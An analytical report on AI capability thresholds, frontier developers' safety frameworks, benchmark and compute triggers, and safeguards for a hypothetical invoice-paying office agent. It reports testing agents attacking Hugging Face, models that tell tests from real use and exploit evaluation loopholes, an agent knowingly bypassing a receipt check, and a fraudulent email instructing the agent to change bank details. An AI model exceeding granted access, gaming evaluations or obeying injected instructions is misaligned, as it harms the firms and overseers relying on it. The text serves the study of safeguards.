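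Under the policy, meeting the threshold calls for measures such as ambitious security research, logs of all critical AI development and systematic checks on how models behave. The policy also lists stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic doesn't promise to adopt those on its own. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that on 30 November the company announced it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January.

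Clymer and colleagues had proposed a stronger check on developers' judgement. Independent experts would write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and regulators would weigh it against the developer's safety case. METR's review is a step in that direction, but Anthropic's own executives still made the decision.

### OpenAI: doubt as a reason to act

OpenAI tracks risks in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes automated evaluations that keep pace with frequent releases, and slower "deep dives" in which experts check that the automated tests measure the right things. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

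In April 2025 the group determined that two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did not reach the High threshold in any of the three areas. This was an ordinary use of the inability argument, in which models that score below the threshold need no High-level safeguards.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, paused some of the work and slowed the model's development, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, still describes the evidence as preliminary. By then the company was securing its research environments and monitoring more of its models' reasoning.

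The added monitoring used about 20% more computing power, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 1 September, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI had therefore acted for 25 days without knowing whether the model met it. Anthropic had also acted on Opus 4 without first establishing that the model met the relevant threshold.

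The attack on Hugging Face exposed a gap in the inability argument. Goemans and colleagues wrote their template for release decisions, but OpenAI's agents attacked a real company during testing, before any release decision. A developer that waits until release to show that a model is harmless may be too late, because testing can give the model a chance to do harm.

Once a model reaches Critical, OpenAI has to rely on control. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that in November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed to find software flaws and work out how to attack them, to only a few customers it had checked. OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla classified as high severity. No one could argue that such a model is unable to help an attacker, so its safety depends on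 who can use it and how well OpenAI monitors them.

### Google DeepMind: an early-warning line

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. The company runs early-warning evaluations for each area of risk, with alert thresholds set low enough that a model should reach them before it becomes dangerous. Company councils review the evidence and approve the response.

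In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking, though Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the critical level. The company responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. Unlike a single cutoff between safe and unsafe, an alert threshold gives a developer something to do when a danger is close but unproven.

The system has the same weakness as other inability arguments. If poor elicitation keeps a model's score below the alert threshold, the developer loses both the safeguard and the warning that it may soon need one. Lowering the threshold helps only if the extra margin is larger than the error in the score. That margin may have to be very wide, because a better set-up can raise a score many times over, as GPT-4 Turbo's results on buffer overflows showed.

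### General measures as triggers

None of these three policies names a general-intelligence test as grounds for adding or removing a safeguard. Clymer and colleagues come closest. They list Chollet's 2019 work on measuring intelligence under "general reasoning" among existing dangerous-capability evaluations, but don't explain which harm it would help rule out.

A general-intelligence test could help with one weak point in the inability argument, which is that a model might invent a way of causing harm that the red team never considered. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers could argue against this possibility by evaluating the model's ability to plan. A model that reliably fails to work out unfamiliar situations, even in a good harness, is somewhat less likely to find a route that no expert foresaw. But a general-intelligence test would only supplement direct tests, because a model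 can do plenty of harm by well-known methods.

Developers and lawmakers have also used broader measures as triggers for closer examination. In 2024, Magic, a start-up that builds AI programming tools, adopted a policy based on LiveCodeBench, a regularly updated set of programming problems. If one of Magic's models scored above 50%, the company would have to put a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations in place before substantial further development or public release. The benchmark measures programming rather than general intelligence, and Magic did not claim that solving 50% of the problems was dangerous.

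Anthropic's 2024 policy included a similar checkpoint for software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching it would be a sign that a model was approaching the thresholds for AI research, and that Anthropic should have stricter security ready or nearly ready.

METR has written a template policy for developers whose models are behind the frontier. It includes conditions that compare a developer's models with the leading models of early 2024 and with human experts on easy-to-run benchmarks. If any condition stops holding, the developer must run more intensive tests for hazardous abilities.

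Computing power can also trigger evaluations. In the first version of its framework, Google DeepMind aimed to re-evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

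The Commission can also designate a model below that line, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act that include the model's size, training data, number of users and benchmark results. One consideration is how well the model adapts to "new, distinct tasks", which is close to what ARC Prize tries to measure. A high ARC-AGI-3 score could therefore help show that a model needs closer regulation, though the Act does not mention the test.

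The Act also lets a developer argue that a model above the computing threshold does not pose a systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The developer could cite failed general-intelligence tests as evidence. The Commission can reject the argument, and it should if those failures are the only evidence.

| General measure | What happens when a model or developer crosses the line |
|---|---|
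| Magic (2024): 50% on a programming benchmark | Full testing for dangerous abilities |
| Anthropic (2024): software tasks of two to eight hours | Preparation for stricter security |
| METR's template: cheap benchmarks | More intensive testing |
| Google DeepMind (2024): sixfold computing power | A new round of evaluations |
| EU AI Act: 10²⁵ operations in training | Legal duties to evaluate the model and reduce risks |
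| Anthropic (2026): doubled pace of progress | Stronger security, monitoring and review |

Anthropic's 2026 threshold comes closest to letting a general test determine safeguards. METR measured the pace of progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A broad index suits this threshold because, if AI improves much faster in general, many specific threats could arrive before anyone has prepared for them. The threshold depends on how quickly scores are rising, so a model's failure on any one benchmark hardly affects it.

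#### Triggering a test or excusing a safeguard

A company can use a general measure to decide when to examine a model more closely, or to justify going without a safeguard. Errors in the measure are more dangerous in the second case. If Magic's benchmark underestimated a model that the company had other reasons to test, the mistake would do no harm. If a company cancelled its security measures because a model failed ARC-AGI-3, the same kind of mistake could let someone steal a dangerous model.

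The distinction weakens when a developer has only one trigger. Magic did not have to test its models for dangerous abilities until they reached 50%, so with a low score it could skip both the tests and any safeguards they might have justified. METR's template reduces this problem by adding another kind of condition, such as not training specially on chemical or biological data. That condition could catch a biology model that does badly on every general benchmark. A fixed testing schedule would also help because it does not depend on any score.

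#### Arguments over general triggers

General triggers take little time and effort to measure. A programming benchmark takes hours to run, whereas METR needed 11 weeks to investigate Anthropic, and the laboratory trial of AI assistance needed 153 volunteers. Developers can estimate computing power before training starts. A published number is hard to overlook, and outsiders can sometimes check it. A general trigger doesn't require anyone to predict what form harm will take, so it could lead testers to examine a model whose dangers nobody had listed.

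The case against using general measures, such as test scores and computing power, is that they are poor guides to specific harms. Protein models can pose biological risks after far less training than a large chatbot, while a harmless puzzle-solver such as the Tiny Recursive Model can do well on ARC-AGI-1. Computing power becomes a worse guide as algorithms improve. If their efficiency tripled every year, a developer could match a model trained at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations two years later with only about 1.1 × 10²⁴.

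A benchmark score also depends on how the test is set up. Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, just below a hypothetical safety trigger of 50%, but well above 50% with the provider's own memory features. Developers would have an incentive to report the lower score.

Supporters can reply that a trigger doesn't have to diagnose anything. A false alarm leads only to some extra testing, so regulators can set the threshold low, require the best available harness and combine several measures. They can also update the threshold as algorithms improve, and the EU's law allows the Commission to do this. These replies answer most of the complaint about false alarms, but no general threshold, however low, will catch a small model built for one dangerous purpose.

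A trigger set low enough to include every leading model gives the largest developers no new information, because they test each major release for dangerous abilities whatever it scores on general benchmarks. For example, OpenAI issued its first warning about Astra's hacking ability on 7 August, almost four weeks before ARC Prize published the model's scores. Triggers based on general benchmarks are more useful for smaller developers, who may not test for dangerous abilities at all, and for regulators deciding which models to examine first.

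## Which safeguards a diagnosis can help to design

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind write their policies for models they are still developing. A firm that buys access to a finished model has the more practical problem of choosing safeguards for a weakness it already knows about.

The firm can use that knowledge to leave out a safeguard because the system is too weak to need one, add a safeguard because the system makes mistakes, or prepare a safeguard before the weakness disappears. A wrong diagnosis has very different consequences in each case.

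### Leaving out, adding and preparing safeguards

The most dangerous way to use a diagnosis is to justify leaving out a safeguard, because the firm is then relying on its own argument that the model can't do something, and every step of that argument has to hold. It is usually safer to leave out a safeguard because the model lacks access than because it lacks ability. A model that can only send text to one employee needs no spending limit, because it has no way to spend money. That stays true when the provider swaps in a stronger model, and the firm can confirm it from the account settings without running a test.

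Adding a safeguard to an unreliable system is much safer. If the diagnosis is wrong, the firm pays for some unnecessary checks and may choose the wrong ones. For example, a rule that made an agent choose a plan and stick to it might help GPT-5.5, which never settled on a theory, but hurt Opus 4.7, which settled on one too early. If GPT-5.5 failed to settle only because the harness deleted its reasoning, the firm should preserve that reasoning instead of adding the rule. When the cause is uncertain, the firm should prefer checks that catch bad results regardless of their cause.

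A diagnosis can show a firm which safeguards it would need if the model improved, because a model's weakness can protect the firm by accident. For example, there may be no rule that stops an agent from changing a supplier's bank details, and nothing has gone wrong only because the agent can't find the right screen. A firm that knows this can write the rule before a new model finds the screen. The diagnosis is useful for this even though the firm expects it to become outdated.

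### An office agent with access to email and payments

Suppose a firm connects an agent to its email and payment systems and asks it to pay suppliers' invoices. The safeguards below are inferred from ARC Prize's study of its games, not from a workplace trial.

In the games, agents most often failed by correctly identifying what an action did but misjudging how the whole system worked. ARC Prize expects agents to repeat this failure when they are used for work.

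In the firm's payment system, a red warning holds back an invoice until someone confirms that the goods have arrived. When the agent clicks "Confirm receipt" on one of these invoices, the warning disappears and the payment goes out, and the agent concludes that the button clears errors. The goods had arrived, so the payment is correct and nobody notices the agent's mistake. The next week the agent uses the button to pay an invoice for goods that never came.

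ARC Prize's games let a player undo a move or restart a level, so acting on a wrong theory wastes only moves, whereas the firm may never get a bank transfer back. The firm should require a person's approval before the agent does anything irreversible, such as sending money, emailing outsiders, deleting records or changing a supplier's bank details. Reading invoices and drafting replies need no approval. The person approving a payment should see the order and the warehouse's delivery note as well as the agent's summary, because the summary will include the agent's claim that someone confirmed receipt.

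A simple rule shows which payments are worth a person's time. Review pays for itself when

p × c × L > h

where p is the chance that the payment is wrong, c is the share of wrong payments that the reviewer catches, L is the loss from a wrong payment and h is the cost of one review. Say a review costs $2 and catches 80% of errors. If the agent gets one payment in 100 wrong, the firm should review every payment above $250. If it gets one in 1,000 wrong, the line moves to $2,500, and at one in 10,000 it moves to $25,000. A more reliable agent needs fewer reviews, but large payments still justify them. Reviewers may also grow careless when they almost never find an error. If they catch only 40%, each of these amounts doubles.

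Narrow permissions limit the damage when a reviewer misses something. The agent could be allowed to prepare payments only to suppliers already on the firm's list, with no ability to release them and no access to "Confirm receipt", which is for the warehouse staff. A cap of $5,000 a day, with a weekly check of the accounts, would limit the loss from a repeated mistake to $25,000 over five working days. The payment software should enforce these limits, because an agent that misunderstands a button may also misunderstand a written instruction.

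The failure in the example also began with a success that the agent misread. ARC Prize warns that without an explicit check on why a model won a level, the model will carry its misconception into the next one. The firm could make the agent test any new step in a copy of the payment system before relying on it. The agent would write down what it thinks the button does, then try it on a made-up invoice for goods that never arrived. If the button only cleared errors, the warning would disappear and nothing else would change. If a new delivery record appeared, that theory would be wrong. Asking the agent to explain itself isn't enough, because it can explain a wrong theory fluently.

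ARC Prize's claim about office agents is a prediction based on games, and the evidence from real work is less specific. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that leading systems still have trouble "recovering from basic errors in longer workflows". This finding makes ARC Prize's prediction more plausible, but it covers many kinds of error and doesn't show how often an agent misjudges the system it is working in.

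The firm could take its own invoices from last quarter, have the agent process them in the copy, compare the results with what its staff paid, and sort the errors by cause. If most of the errors are misread amounts, reading each amount a second time would help more than testing the agent's theories.

### What still works once the weakness is gone

Now suppose that the provider releases a model that understands the payment system perfectly. Some of the safeguards keep their value and some lose most of it:

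| Safeguard | While the agent misjudges the system | Once it understands the system |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before irreversible actions | Catches payments that follow from a wrong theory | Still catches fraud and deliberate shortcuts, if reviewers stay alert |
| Narrow permissions | Limit the loss from a mistake | Still limit the loss, unless the agent can break through the software |
| Checks on why a step succeeded | Expose a wrong theory before the agent reuses it | Find little, because the theory is now right |

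An agent that understands what "Confirm receipt" means might click it anyway, because its task is to clear the queue of unpaid invoices. In the firm's records, this would look the same as the earlier mistake. A reviewer who compares the invoice with the delivery note would stop both. Testing the agent in a copy of the system might not, because the agent could behave well there and still take the shortcut in the real system. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

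Understanding the system doesn't protect the agent from bad instructions. A fraudster could email the agent an instruction to replace a supplier's account number. If the agent has no permission to change bank details, the attack fails however the agent interprets the email.

Permissions are only as strong as the software that enforces them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so while OpenAI was testing them. A model that is better at hacking makes a spending limit both more necessary and harder to enforce. The firm would then need separate credentials for the agent and monitoring that the agent can't alter, and the original diagnosis would not have suggested either.

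### Ability and the autonomy people grant

The same model could be nearly harmless in one office and a serious risk in another, depending on how much autonomy it has. *Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, rates ability and autonomy separately. It measures ability by how well a system performs compared with skilled people and how wide a range of tasks it can do. Autonomy has six levels. At the lowest, people do everything themselves. At the next four, AI serves as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and then an expert that leads the work. At the highest, it acts entirely on its own.

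Greater ability makes more autonomy possible, but designers and users still choose how much to grant. Morris and colleagues note that even when fully self-driving cars are widely available, people may want a car with no automation to teach a new driver or to drive in extreme weather that makes sensors unreliable.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, also treat autonomy as a deliberate design decision. They define five levels by the role that is left for the user. For the invented firm, the roles might work like this:

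| User's role | What the agent does with the invoices |
|---|---|
| Operator | Fills in a payment form when the user tells it to |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the user |
| Consultant | Runs the process and asks the user's advice on unclear invoices |
| Approver | Handles routine payments and asks for a decision on risky ones |
| Observer | Pays everything itself while the user watches |

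The damage from one misunderstood button would differ from row to row, even though the ARC-AGI-3 score would be the same. An operator would probably notice the missing delivery note, but an observer might see it only after the money had gone.

Two other works draw rules from this. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations' in-house agents that is unrelated to the ARC tests, adopts the five roles and requires stricter controls as autonomy rises. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that people give up more control with each step towards autonomy, and it opposes the last step altogether. Firms buy agents to avoid supervising every action, which is hard to reconcile with this position. But the office example supports a milder version, in which the firm grants autonomy action by action and leaves irreversible payments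 until last.

Morris and colleagues also expect the risks to change as systems improve. They think mistakes in carrying out tasks will probably matter less once a system matches the top tenth of skilled adults at most cognitive tasks. One risk they list at full autonomy is misalignment, where a system pursues goals its users did not intend. A firm that removed its approval step as soon as the error rate fell might therefore do so just as another reason to keep it appeared.

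The higher levels of autonomy may work well only if a system asks for help when it needs it. ARC-AGI-3 can't test this, because the player has no one to ask. The firm could test it by giving the agent some invoices it can't resolve from the records and counting how often it asks for help.

Morris and colleagues describe which levels of ability make each kind of use likely to succeed, but nothing in their scheme stops a firm from granting autonomy before a model has the matching ability. A careless firm can give full payment access to a model that has failed every relevant test. A diagnosis is most useful to such a firm, as a reason to take the access away.

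### Whether present limits justify lighter safeguards

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award and now heads the start-up AMI Labs, makes the best-known case for waiting until there is a credible design for advanced AI. The forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes him comparing worry about controlling superhuman AI today to worry about turbojet safety in 1920. Engineers made cars and aircraft safe by gradually improving them, and he thinks nobody can do this for AI without a credible design. PYMNTS's *Meta Science Chief Says AI Still Has Much to Learn* reports that he told the Financial Times the debate on existential risk was premature until a design could "rival a cat in terms of learning capabilities".

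Yann LeCun has not changed his mind since. In September 2026, he told an audience in Paris that language models are very limited and not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). Two weeks later, he said he had no concerns about human extinction (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026).

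This is an argument for leaving out only the safeguards against an AI takeover. According to a Korean news report, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), LeCun said in October that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that AI development would be safer than building jets if it had proper safety standards. He was objecting to calls to slow AI development.

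His best point is that people may waste effort protecting against a system nobody has designed, and the protection may not fit the system that arrives. But an exception he made in Seoul weakens his case. He said current AI mostly replays what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. Attackers need skill with software, and that skill is behind the cyberattack results of 2026. AI can also cause harm by replaying existing knowledge, for example in biology.

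Gradual improvement also depends on failures that people survive and learn from. LeCun accepts that getting safety slightly wrong could hurt some people, as it did with cars and aircraft, but denies that it could wipe out humanity. Anyone who thinks a single failure could be catastrophic will reject the comparison. The attack on Hugging Face fits his account in that OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards. It fits less well with his remark, reported by Fortune (2023), that if people realise an AI is unsafe, "you just don't build it", because OpenAI had already built the agents when it found out what they would do.

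The turbojet is also an awkward example. In the 2023 version, LeCun set the comparison in 1930. Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet engine that January, and the first jet aircraft flew in 1939. Someone who started working on jet safety in 1930 would have had a design to work from and nine years before the first flight.

#### Unreliable systems and the milestone of AGI

Another response to present limits is to ask for different safeguards instead of fewer. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, defines AGI as requiring "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", in a definition that Morris and colleagues quote. If a system falls short because it is unreliable, its users need approval steps, narrow permissions and ways to reverse its mistakes.

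This argument applies well to the office agent but less well to misuse. A firm can't tolerate an agent that sends one payment in a hundred to the wrong account, while an attacker can run an unreliable model again. A model can be too unreliable to trust with invoices and still need strict limits on who may use it, so safeguards against mistakes are needed in addition to those against misuse.

Others argue that whether a system counts as AGI should make no difference to policy. In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University write that a company's announcement that it had built AGI would not help anyone decide which safety measures to take. They imagine a stronger version of OpenAI's o3 that can find and run any program on the internet. It would beat people at chess by downloading a chess engine and might meet some definitions of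 AGI. It would still fail at many real tasks and could not learn from experience without further training.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish capability (how well a system solves the tasks it is given) from power (what it can change in the world). They argue that people decide how much power a system has by choosing its environment and access. They expect businesses to have strong reasons not to use AI without proper oversight, and they want regulation to reinforce those reasons. On this view, passing or failing an ARC test should not change a system's safeguards much, because its permissions matter more than its score.

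The distinction is useful for the firm with the invoices, which controls what its agent can access. It is less reliable for a model that can hack, because the model can use its capability to gain access that nobody granted. Business incentives did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face. In one concession to sudden change, Kapoor and Narayanan want early warning of AI that speeds up its own improvement. They point out that a system could do this without being AGI, or reach AGI without doing it.

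In *The term AGI is almost useless*, Toner suggests that people who expect AI to change everything at some point should name the milestone they have in mind and explain why it matters. Her examples include fully automated AI research and AI that adapts as well as humans do. A safeguard can be tied to fully automated AI research much more easily than to AGI, as Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "generality debt" for cases where developers rely on a tool's flexibility to postpone decisions about engineering or the tool's effects on society, and waiting for AGI before choosing safeguards is an example.

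#### Waiting for a warning

LeCun's position assumes that people will recognise the moment to start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for decades, argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that they will not. He begins with an experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out forms. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but students sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. People look to others to learn whether they may react. A fire alarm works because it makes reacting socially acceptable, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door.

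Yudkowsky expects signs that AGI is near, but no clear alarm, because each sign is "always going to be arguable". Experts close to a breakthrough have often misjudged how near it was. In 1901 Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known researchers who thought AGI was far off to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. They hesitated, and only two answered.

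The events of 2026 partly support his view. Within weeks of Amodei's call to slow the race to build the most advanced models, LeCun dismissed the danger while speaking in Paris and Seoul. Both men were looking at much the same systems and incidents.

One reader of the essay, who expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did, objected that his argument didn't treat the evidence as a matter of probability, since an inconclusive sign can still shift the odds. Another pointed out that people obey fire alarms because schools drill them from childhood, so they might also learn to respond to an arbitrary sign if they agreed on it in advance.

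Capability thresholds are an attempt to plan a response before a dangerous capability appears. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. OpenAI's response to Astra in August 2026 is the best evidence that such planning can work, because the company slowed development before it knew whether the model had crossed the threshold. But a company that sets its own threshold can also change it.

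Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early may entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their report makes no policy recommendations, so it doesn't settle how to choose. The three uses of a diagnosis suggest part of an answer. Safeguards that are easy to remove, such as approval steps, can be added early on weak evidence, because a mistake can be corrected. Security for a model's weights also has to come early, because nobody can take back a stolen copy. The case for waiting is strongest for expensive, permanent rules aimed at a system that doesn't exist yet, which is close to what LeCun objects to.

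### How long a safeguard takes to build

Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If people knew that aliens would land in thirty years, they would start preparing now. Anyone who preferred to wait should be able to produce a schedule showing what to do and when to start. A developer who leaves out a safeguard because a model is weak owes the same kind of schedule, and the latest starting date is easy to state:

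latest start = date when the weakness ends − time needed to build the safeguard

Nobody knows when the weakness will end, and expert forecasts are an unreliable guide. In a survey of 352 AI researchers that Yudkowsky discusses, those asked about occupations gave a combined forecast of a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. Those asked about tasks instead gave 44 years. One reader suggested that the first group's answers were so late partly because they had just estimated dates for a series of easier jobs.

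Another reader compared the uncertainty to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. The expected wait is twenty rolls, and it is still twenty rolls just before the one comes up. If a weakness is equally likely to end in any month, then

chance that it ends before the safeguard is ready = 1 − e^(−B/D)

where B is the time needed to build the safeguard and D is the average life of the weakness. Two values for D come from how quickly models saturated ARC-AGI-3 (about five months, in the better harness) and ARC-AGI-2 (at most 16 months).

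| Time needed | Example of a measure that took about this long | Chance that the weakness ends first, if it lasts 5 months on average | If it lasts 16 months on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | OpenAI's first extra controls on Astra | 18% | 6% |
| 11 weeks | METR's investigation of Anthropic | 40% | 15% |
| 6 months | The longest gap Anthropic allowed between evaluations from late 2024 | 70% | 31% |
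| 20 months | From Anthropic's first policy in 2023 to its first use of Level 3 protections | 98% | 71% |

These build times are rough. METR's investigation was a check rather than a safeguard, and Anthropic's 20 months include a long period when it had no model that needed the stricter protections. The lifetimes of weaknesses come from puzzle tests that developers were eager to beat, and a weakness in handling a firm's invoices might last longer. Even so, a developer that waits for a weakness to end before starting on a safeguard that takes a year to build will probably be too late. If the safeguard takes a month and the possible loss is small, the developer can wait for early signs that the weakness is ending. An 18% chance of being late is tolerable for a spending cap but much too high for protection against the theft of a dangerous model.

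Nobody knows how long some safeguards will take to develop. Bengio wrote in 2024, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, that people were racing to build systems smarter than themselves without a reliable method for making those systems' goals compatible with human ones. Without an estimate of how long the research will take, a developer can't work back from a deadline to decide when to start. That is a reason to start early, and not to let a system act on its own in the meantime merely because today's version is too weak to do much harm.

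Unlike the developer, the firm with the office agent can keep the version it has tested until the provider withdraws it. Before it changes models, it can run the old invoices through the new one and put any missing permissions in place. But it can't control which models fraudsters use to write false invoices, so its checks on suppliers can't wait for its own upgrade.
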